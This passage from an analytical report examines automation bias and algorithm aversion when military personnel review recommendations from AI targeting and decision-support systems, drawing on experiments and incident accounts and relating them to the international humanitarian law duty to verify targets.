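Researchers used to think that automation bias arose only when people had several tasks at once, as in the 1993 experiment. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify, but they caution that few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment that Lyell helped to run, found both kinds of error, but they were no more common when tasks were more complex or were interrupted. Complexity may therefore contribute to the bias, but the evidence is unsettled.

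The output of some military systems is much easier to check than that of others. An analyst can check an image model's label against the picture. But if a system rates a man as a likely militant because of his phone contacts, travel and changes of address, the analyst has to examine all those records and know how common that pattern is among civilians. An analyst in a hurry may check only something simple, such as whether the target is a man.

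#### Shared blame

People may also try less hard when they share responsibility with a machine. Aviation Today compares this with research showing that people clap less loudly in a group than alone. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. But they reported this feeling afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid most may simply have been describing what they did.

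In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Neither an instruction to verify the aid's advice nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed as many events that the aid did not announce. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since the trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

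Commanders may follow AI recommendations to protect their careers, according to an article for the Modern War Institute by Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist. A commander who follows personal judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed an AI recommendation can say he used the most advanced tool available. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software because it lowered their professional risk, even though many of them did not consider it particularly reliable.

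A commander may know exactly how unreliable a system is and still follow it to avoid blame. As Jovchevski and colleagues point out, this kind of deference is not automation bias. Training about bias would not prevent it, but changing how a force treats officers who override the system and turn out to be wrong might.

#### Advice that fits expectations

Some experiments in Romeo and Conti's review found no automation bias. In one of them, participants deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts did not trust the software in general, but they accepted its advice when it matched a stereotype. They were more likely to dismiss a teacher with a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than if the name sounded Dutch.

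Selectively accepting advice that fits one's expectations would be especially harmful if a system has learned from systematically wrong labels. Reviewers who share the expectations that led analysts to mislabel rescue workers as fighters will find the system's advice convincing when it repeats that mistake. They might reject its random errors but accept this one.

### When people reject good advice

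People often lose trust in an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it performs better than they do. First impressions also affect how much people rely on a system. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors from over-reliance but underestimated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors.

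Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore a system, and they are likely when the base rate is low. In the earlier example with 5,000 fighters among a million adults, about 31 per cent of the people marked were fighters. An analyst who investigated ten names would find about seven civilians and might start to ignore the list. The analyst would be right to refuse a strike based on the mark alone, but refusing even to investigate marked people would be algorithm aversion, because a marked person is about 62 times as likely to be a fighter as a random adult.

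The analysts who stopped using Maven in Somalia are not a clear case of aversion, since more than half of its detections were reportedly wrong. People's stated opinions of a system also do not reliably predict whether they will rely on it. In another study in the review, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

### Time and procedure

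Even an unbiased reviewer needs time to check each person. At the middle threshold in the earlier example with 20,000 fighters, the system marked 27,800 people, 9,800 of them civilians. Reviewing them all would take about 154 hours at 20 seconds each, the time one officer reported for Lavender, or 13,900 hours at 30 minutes each. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect.

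Suppose the quick review catches 30 per cent of the false positives and wrongly rejects no fighters. It removes 2,940 civilians and leaves 6,860 wrongly flagged, so precision rises only from 65 to 72 per cent. The 30 per cent is an assumption, but the students in the 1999 experiment did little better. They resisted 35 per cent of the wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges.

The outcome also depends on what happens to names that nobody has reviewed. Suppose a team has 2,000 hours, enough to spend 30 minutes on each of 4,000 randomly chosen names, and identifies 90 per cent of the civilians among them. If only reviewed names can become targets, the list will contain about 2,590 fighters and 141 civilians. If unreviewed names also stay on the list, about 8,530 civilians remain, more than after the quick review of everybody. A commander who wants a long list has a reason to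 keep the unreviewed names.

Cutting staff can also reduce the time for review. About 20 people using Maven reportedly matched the efficiency of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If each group had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, the old cell would have had more than two people per target, while each Maven user would have had 50 targets, or about 14 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift with no other duties. Much of the old cell's work may have been clerical, so this does not prove that the smaller team checks less. But the comparison did not measure how many wrong targets either group caught.

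Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if Lavender's operators had too little time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that describing errors as "over-reliance" can lead organisations to retrain their staff when the errors have other causes. Teaching analysts to be more sceptical cannot solve the problem if the army gives them only 20 seconds per person.

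The effect of time pressure on people who can still check the advice is less clear. Time pressure did not make the pathology experts defer to the AI more often, but their estimates got much worse when they followed wrong advice under pressure. In another experiment, which Romeo and Conti describe, the AI influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision, although they resisted its influence better in tasks that required more logic.

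### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had misclassified both aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute the incidents partly to how the Army had taught crews to use the Patriot. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The system had also earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents it was running in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target.

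The case for automation bias is strongest if the operators complied despite having noticed that some of the displays were wrong, as Jovchevski and colleagues write. But the Army's guidance warned that crews facing a ballistic missile would have very little time to decide. If the operators could not have checked the classification in time, their approval reflects the procedure more than their trust in the system. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including the displays, the software and the operating rules.

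The Navy took a different approach with AEGIS, a similar combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Navy training put more weight on human decisions and stressed that the equipment could fail. However, their main evidence for that training is a manual from 1991, three years after the cruiser *Vincennes* used AEGIS and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

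On their account, AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin present the shootdown as algorithm aversion and write that the crew rejected the system's output, but the 2024 account, which Kahn also co-wrote, says the crew did not seem to recognise the information. People can only reject advice they have understood. If the crew misread the display, they may have believed they were acting on what AEGIS showed, and greater trust in the system would not have saved the airliner.

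## Experiments on AI advice with military personnel

Most experiments on automation bias have tested students, clinicians or pilots, and only a few have tested military personnel on targeting decisions. In several of those few, participants trusted an AI less than a human source, contrary to what many critics of military AI expect.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course in international relations, so the sample was not limited to students of technical subjects. The team compared them with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

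The public group came from a larger survey in 2022, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This last result is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

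Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their initial answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. They described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

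The team measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
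| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimates are more useful than the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, because those figures include rounds where the advice was right. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

Differences in skill may explain part of this gap. There were only two possible answers, so the public's 52 per cent in practice was barely better than guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have fully accounted for differences in skill.

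#### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The figures probably overstate the difference. The team meant to count only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals suggest that it counted all the advice. About four in nine of the cadets' 1,180 easier rounds should have included AI advice, or about 524 rounds, which is close to the 516 in the analysis.

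If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of 258 cases, or 89 per cent. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and kept it. If their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, and they would have refused it in about 30. Wrong advice would have contradicted them in about 199 rounds, and they accepted it in 20. The cadets would then have accepted about half of the correct advice that contradicted them but only a tenth of the wrong advice, which is a fairly good performance.

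Kahn and colleagues point out that some participants may have kept their answer because they were confident in it, so even a real refusal to follow the AI's advice does not necessarily show distrust of AI.

#### Training and reputation

The team suggests that West Point's teaching about AI may have protected the cadets, but says the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on knowledge and experience of AI, but these scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the team controlled for group. The groups also differed in other ways. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadets and 57 per cent of the public group, which came from nine countries and took part three years earlier.

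The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still undergoing tests. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside a laboratory it usually makes sense to prefer a tested system. But claims about testing can be wrong. In the earlier example of the mislabelled rescue workers, a routine test gave a precision of 95 per cent when the true figure was 81 per cent.

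### AI compared with human sources

Another way to measure trust in AI is to present target intelligence as coming from either software or a human analyst. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky did this in two experiments on combat decisions with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica they had built of a targeting AI-DSS. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

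Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from an intelligence officer rather than the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

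This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that soldiers automatically defer to AI. The sample is large, the participants belong to an army that uses such systems, and the screen resembled a real one. But comparing two sources of advice can't show whether people trust both too much. Suppose participants approved 80 per cent of mistaken strikes proposed by an analyst and 70 per cent of those proposed by software. This would count as algorithm aversion, even though participants approved most of the software's mistaken strikes.

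Reluctance is not necessarily an error either. If the software is less reliable than the analysts, people should approve fewer strikes on its advice. Extra caution is also easy to defend when a strike may kill many civilians, because a wrong approval would do more harm.

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. This is an improvement if the details help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. But details can also make a mistake more persuasive, as the heat maps did for radiologists when the AI was wrong. A smaller gap between AI and human sources does not show which effect occurred.

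The result is also compatible with the unnamed Israeli officers' account of how staff adopted Lavender's lists. A soldier may distrust software in a survey and still approve the targets it recommends when the army permits it and commanders want more targets. The research team's project page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey with simulated scenarios, so the participants' answers had no consequences. The page also mentions reports about AI targeting in Gaza, and some participants may have answered more cautiously because they knew of that controversy.

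#### French pilots with two conflicting sources

French military aircrew also preferred a human source. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 student pilots and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators, all men. The simulated mission was an air attack close to friendly troops. In each of 64 rounds, a human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone supplied pictures of two different places that both matched the target's description. The screen listed each source's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and participants had five seconds to choose a picture.

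When both sources had the same stated reliability, the experienced aircrew chose the human controller's picture 71 per cent of the time. The students also preferred the controller, but less strongly. The team had expected the aircrew to favour the controller less than the students did, because earlier research suggested that older and more experienced people rely more on automation.

Preferring the controller to the AI does not reduce accuracy when both are equally reliable, but it does when the AI is more reliable. The preference weakened when the drone had the higher stated reliability, but the students still chose the controller's picture 37 per cent of the time, and the experienced aircrew 28 per cent. If the stated figures had been true, both groups would have hit the wrong place more often than necessary.

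The researchers matched the pictures so that neither looked more likely to show the target, so the experiment did not test whether aircrew can spot a wrong recommendation. Participants had little to go on except the source and its reliability figure. They mostly followed the figure, much as the West Point cadets responded to the claim that an adviser had been tested. In a real cockpit, a reliability figure from a flawed test would look as authoritative as one from a sound test.

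### Video labels that made no detectable difference

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a person appeared, carrying either a gun or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The AI's supposed advice appeared on the image. The cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

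Some clips carried correct labels that imitated image-recognition software, some carried wrong ones, and others had no labels. The researchers analysed two series of clips, each in a sharper and a less sharp version. In all four analyses, the labels made no statistically significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, but say it would be hasty to conclude that such labels never influence anyone.

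Their caution is justified, because a sample this small can miss a substantial effect. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, divided among the four analyses. For the sharper clips of the first series, the chance of a correct decision in a typical clip was about 70 per cent, according to the researchers' model. The estimated effect of correct labels was exactly zero, but within the margin of error they could have raised that chance to about 78 per cent or lowered it to about 61 per cent. In the second series the typical figure was about 95 per cent, which left little room for improvement.

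The researchers also estimated a single effect of labels across all the clips in a series, which could hide an effect that occurs only in some clips. In the sharper clips of the first series, cadets made the right decision only about 30 per cent of the time when the person held a camera, according to the model, which means they usually shot someone who was unarmed. Correct labels had the most room to improve decisions in these clips.

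The cadets also had good reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong, and half the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, so they gave no useful information about whether someone was holding a gun. The warning alone does not explain the result, because the students in the 1999 flight experiment were also warned and still followed most of the wrong instructions. However, those students had a reason to trust their aid, which was right in 88 of 100 events.

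Checking a label in this experiment took almost no effort, because the person and the object were on the same screen. An officer who receives a target's coordinates from a database has to find other evidence to notice that the entry is out of date. The Australian result therefore provides little evidence about errors like the one at Minab.

### Reversals after random advice

Civilian participants in a simulated drone mission deferred to an AI much more readily. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment with 135 people from a university and another with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.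 A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

| | University experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The participants deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could make mistakes and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. In the online experiment, people reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and 67.9 per cent when a talking humanoid disagreed.

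Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it was, because the robot was guessing. It was more reasonable given what the participants knew. When two independent judges disagree about a question with two possible answers, the more accurate one is more likely to be right, so a participant who was right 72 per cent of the time should have deferred to a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time. The participants never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that this robot was guessing.

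Their only clue to the robot's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with such a participant in about four of the 12 rounds, while this one did so in about six, a difference few people would notice. Those who reversed their answers had also been less sure of them, with an average confidence of 49 out of 100 in the university experiment, compared with 66 among those who kept their answers.

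The ability to check the advice may explain the large contrast with the West Point study. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture shown for less than a second. But the participants, tasks and advisers also differed, so the two studies cannot prove this explanation. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with soldiers and police officers.

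In both experiments, people had to answer before they saw any advice. Psychologists have suggested that this order reduces over-reliance, and *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this hypothesis with 150 people who judged the guilt of defendants. But an analyst who opens a list of proposed targets sees the software's judgement first. If the hypothesis is right, experiments that ask for an answer before giving advice understate how much such an analyst will rely on the software.

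### Errors that the operator cannot see

The experiments with military personnel did not reproduce the clustered errors that flawed training data can cause. The West Point advice and the Australian labels were wrong about half the time, and the French aircrew's task had no correct answer. None of these participants used a system that earned their trust over hundreds of good recommendations and then failed on one kind of building.

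Research outside the armed forces suggests that people can keep making such errors after they stop using the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. They often copied the error even when it was noticeable, and continued to make it after the researchers removed the AI. They also carried it over to ambiguous samples. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a later study with a similar task, found that warnings reduced this effect.

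If analysts learn from a system in the same way, replacing a flawed system may not end its errors. Analysts who had spent months approving its labelling of rescue workers as fighters might keep labelling them that way by hand, and developers might then train the new system on those labels. No experiment has tested this with military analysts. Participants in the laboratory could also find the right answer by looking closely at the samples, but an analyst who sees only a man's phone contacts and changes of address may have no comparable way to check.

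The pressure in these experiments was mild too. Participants had a time limit of five or ten seconds, but they were rested, safe and not responsible for anyone's death. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which software marked possible undersea threats for people to assess. Fatigue did not make people worse at detecting threats with the software's help, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. An exhausted analyst might therefore be less likely to ask a colleague to check a wrong target.

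#### Three months with a robot adviser

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a realistic command-post simulation. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

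At the end, the cadets faced a wartime dilemma with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save all the civilians but kill about six million people, while sacrificing all the civilians would kill about four million. After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share who changed was 49 per cent with the robot adviser and 48 per cent with the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again.

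Some cadets followed the robot's recommendation less than others, and several objected to it in principle. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot influenced cadets as a group as much as a human adviser did. Here again, people's stated views of a machine are a poor guide to how much it influences them.

The experiment cannot show whether three months of cooperation made the cadets more trusting, because the researchers did not pose the dilemma at the start or give it to cadets who had just met their adviser. Every cadet also received the advice, so some might have changed their answer only because they heard a new argument. With groups this small, the true difference between robot and human advisers could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma was about values, so the advice could not be factually wrong and the cadets had no data error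 to detect.

Some of the missing evidence may already exist. In the harder rounds at West Point, the experimenters completely hid one of the aircraft's three identifying features, so the cadets could not verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their analysis of automation bias for that reason. The errors in those rounds were still random, but the results could show whether cadets who resist wrong advice when they can check it also resist it when they can't.

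## The legal duty to verify a target

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), checking a recommendation is a duty that does not depend on the operator's temperament. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or approve an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital.

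The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. They have not breached this duty if they did so and still hit a flour warehouse, but they may have breached it if they hit a real rocket store without checking. The duty applies to both the staff officer who puts a building into a strike plan and the commander who approves the strike, but not to software, which has no legal duties.

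Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) points out that this phrase makes the object's present status decisive. A barracks that has become a school is a civilian object, even if the database still lists it as a barracks. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation, and attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

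A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. In its view, a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. The committee's report is not a court judgment, but lawyers often cite it. Natali Gbele cites it in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons from the Minab School Strike* (2026) and adds that a commander who relies on another agency's intelligence must still assess how reliable it is.

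### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have ratified Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law, the rules that states follow consistently and regard as legally required, can still bind them. Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, takes the view in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the Protocol's bans on attacking civilians and its rules on precautions bind all three countries as customary law.

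Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary law both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, so it would apply in Gaza as well as Iran. Most lawyers accept that the duty exists, but they disagree about what "feasible" means and what attackers must do when doubt remains.

### Verification from the legal definition to the strike

Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake can lead to an attack on civilians. Lawyers may carefully establish that a factory makes shells, but their work will not protect civilians if the commander then orders the pilots to fly too high to tell it from a similar civilian factory.

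In the first stage, legal qualification, people decide whom or what they may lawfully attack, which can be a whole class, such as "all active members of armed group X". Wolf says little about this stage because states do not seem to use AI for it. However, the model learns what belongs to the class from labelled training data. If lawyers approve attacks on a group's military wing, but the labellers use "operative" for anyone on the group's payroll, the model will flag a larger class than the lawyers approved. A source made roughly this complaint about Lavender. Verification at this stage therefore includes comparing the labelling instructions with the legal definition.

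Next, the armed force chooses a method for sorting people or objects into targets and non-targets. It may use analysts, software or both. Wolf stresses that software does not necessarily make more mistakes than people. If one method would mark fewer civilians as targets, choosing it is a possible precaution, but planners need error rates for both methods under the conditions they expect. Maven's record in the desert, for example, would have been a poor reason to choose it over analysts where snow was expected.

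The next step is to choose the features that mark a person as a target. Wolf's first precaution here is to find out what share of the people marked would be civilians, because that share determines how many civilians better features could spare. If 20% are civilians, features that halve the errors would spare 100 civilians in every 1,000 people marked. If 1% are civilians, the same improvement would spare five, and a long delay to develop it would be harder to justify.

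Flawed data can distort this calculation. In the earlier example of the mislabelled rescue workers, 5 per cent of the people marked appeared in the test to be civilians, when the true share was 19 per cent. Halving the errors would appear to spare 25 civilians per 1,000 people marked, but would actually spare 95. The armed force might reject a precaution as too burdensome because the bad labels hid most of its benefit.

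At the classification stage, the software marks a target and a person confirms or rejects it. The operator can look at some of the same data and judge whether the result seems right, which Wolf calls a plausibility test, or check something the software has not used. Operators reportedly did the latter when they checked that a person marked by Lavender was male, though this could not protect a male civilian. When the data is flawed, new evidence is usually better, because the phone records that caused the model's error may also mislead the operator. Footage of the man starting his shift at an ambulance station could expose the error.

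Finally, the attackers have to find the person. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli officers used software called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted them when someone on the list had come home. Wolf asks how often such software wrongly reports that a target is home. This could happen even if the list is correct, for example because the target's son now has his phone. Location errors compound errors in the list. If 90 per cent of the people on a list are fighters, and the software locates people correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are fighters, only 81 per cent of strikes will be aimed at a fighter who is actually there. Attacking people at home also raises a problem under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians nearby.

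### Israel's position and the reply

Israel has answered criticism of its AI systems by pointing to the whole targeting process, in which, as Wolf summarises the argument, analysts verify a proposed target the same way they would without AI. The IDF says its rules require an analyst to examine each proposal independently, which supports this argument. If the analyst rebuilds the case from separate sources, they should catch an error in the model.

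This is a good argument about the law, since Article 57 sets the same standard whether a person or software proposed the target. But *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) objects that people underestimate these systems because they assume human review will correct any mistakes. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the reported Israeli practice and argues that software that helps identify and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

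A check that works as well as before can still let more errors through if the list of proposed targets contains more civilians. Suppose analysts catch 90 per cent of the civilians proposed to them. If they receive 100 names, ten of them civilians, they miss one. If software then gives them 1,000 names, 200 of them civilians, they miss 20. In response to Israel, Wolf argues that human review remains essential, but that IHL may also require precautions in the system itself. In this example, planners who could easily remove half of the 200 civilians before the analysts saw the list would have to do so. If the unnamed officers' account of 20-second checks is right, the verification was also not the same as before.

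### The meaning of "feasible"

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Boothby emphasises the first part of this definition, writing that attackers must do "everything practically possible" to verify a target. Wolf emphasises the weighing of humanitarian and military considerations, and regards a precaution as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff, danger to the attackers' own troops or a greater chance that a real target escapes.

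The two readings can give different answers about the warehouse. Suppose the attackers could find out what the workers are unloading by keeping a drone there for another 40 minutes, but the drone would then be unavailable to protect a convoy. On a literal reading of Boothby's phrase, they must wait because keeping the drone there is possible. On Wolf's reading, they must compare the danger to the people in the warehouse with the danger to the convoy.

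Wolf's reading fits the reference to military considerations, which would be pointless if the only test were whether a precaution is possible. It also avoids the absurd result that an attacker must keep checking a target because one more look is nearly always possible. But it lets the attacker decide how much the safety of civilians is worth. Wolf notes that most rules of IHL do not allow this. No state could argue, for example, that the ban on attacking civilians was too burdensome to obey. He adds that even when an attacker may leave out a burdensome precaution, the attack must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. He also says the weighing need not use the proportionality rule's measure, but he does not say what should replace it.

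A more serious problem is that an armed force can itself make verification difficult. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that once fast, AI-supported operations become normal, lawyers and commanders may start to regard fewer precautions as feasible. They mention a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If each check took one analyst half an hour, that pace would require 500 analysts working at once. A command with 50 analysts could truthfully say that it had no time to check every target, but it would have chosen both the pace and the number of analysts.

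Feasibility should therefore cover the planning, when the command still controls these things, as well as the last minutes before a strike. Soldiers under fire from a house may have time only for a glance, while the planners of a first strike on a fixed building may have months. Boothby points out that the long military build-up before 28 February gave planners every opportunity to choose targets carefully. Just Security likewise accepts that feasibility depends on time and resources, but argues that it requires at least reasonably current data.

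### The rule on doubt

Attackers may still be unsure after they have checked everything they can. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers are unsure whether the enemy is using one for military action, they must presume it is not.

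The rule on objects is narrow, as the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). It concerns only how the enemy uses an object, not its location or intended purpose, and it excludes objects that are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes, such as means of transport. The presumption clearly covers a school but may not cover the flour warehouse.

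Both rules also apply only when someone has a doubt. A commander may have no doubt if the software repeats one outdated entry in several displays. The duty to verify is the more important protection against stale data because it applies before any doubt arises.

The United States long rejected a presumption that people and objects are protected from attack. From 2015, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no such rule. It argued that a presumption would require unrealistic certainty in combat and tempt defenders to place military objectives among civilians. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this position and instructed commanders to presume protection unless the information available at the time indicates that the person or object is a military objective. A footnote added that this does not apply courtroom rules of evidence to combat.

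Writing in Articles of War, Nasu and Watts criticised the change, arguing that the new presumption went further than the Protocol because it was not limited to cases of doubt. They asked whether it would make soldiers hesitate, and regarded its status in customary law as unsettled. The revision at least provides a clear starting point for using decision-support software, because everyone the system rates is presumed to be a civilian and a commander has to explain why a score is enough to conclude otherwise.

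#### Whether a precision figure can settle the matter

States allow an attack when some doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, because otherwise no attack could rest on statistics or on most human intelligence. Even a list with a precision of 99 per cent contains one civilian in every 100 people. Britain applies the rule protecting people in cases of doubt only where there is "substantial doubt", and Norway's military manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

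Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that a single level of certainty is "certain enough" for every attack, but software pushes armed forces towards using one. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that the law leaves commanders considerable discretion while AI needs precise parameters, so somebody has to convert legal judgements into numbers. IHL does not supply the threshold that a system needs to turn its ratings of people into a list.

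Schmitt and Schauss have the stronger argument. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a person is a fighter. If he seems about to launch a rocket at a town, and nobody can find out more in time, many commanders would think an attack reasonable. If he is asleep and a drone could watch him for another week, the same 80 per cent chance is a reason to keep watching.

A high precision figure cannot satisfy Article 57 by itself, because it does not show which further checks were feasible. Even with a list that is 99 per cent precise, attackers should normally check recent footage if five minutes of checking would expose half of the remaining errors. An army that knows a list's precision is so low that most people on it are civilians cannot treat a name's presence on the list as verification.

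### Indiscriminate attacks

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. It also prohibits methods and means of combat that attackers cannot direct at one, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The usual examples are inaccurate rockets fired at a city, and a missile that hits the exact house its operators chose seems to be the opposite.

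Wolf argues, however, that even with precise weapons, using software that marks an extremely high share of civilians may amount to an indiscriminate attack if its operators do not correct this. Neither he nor the Protocol gives a figure for that share. In the earlier example with 5,000 fighters among a million adults, a marked person was about 62 times as likely to be a fighter as a random adult, so the system distinguished the two groups quite well. But 69 per cent of the people marked were civilians. Since Article 51 exists to protect civilians, the 69 per cent figure should matter more to a lawyer, and a campaign that attacked everyone on that list would be very hard to defend.

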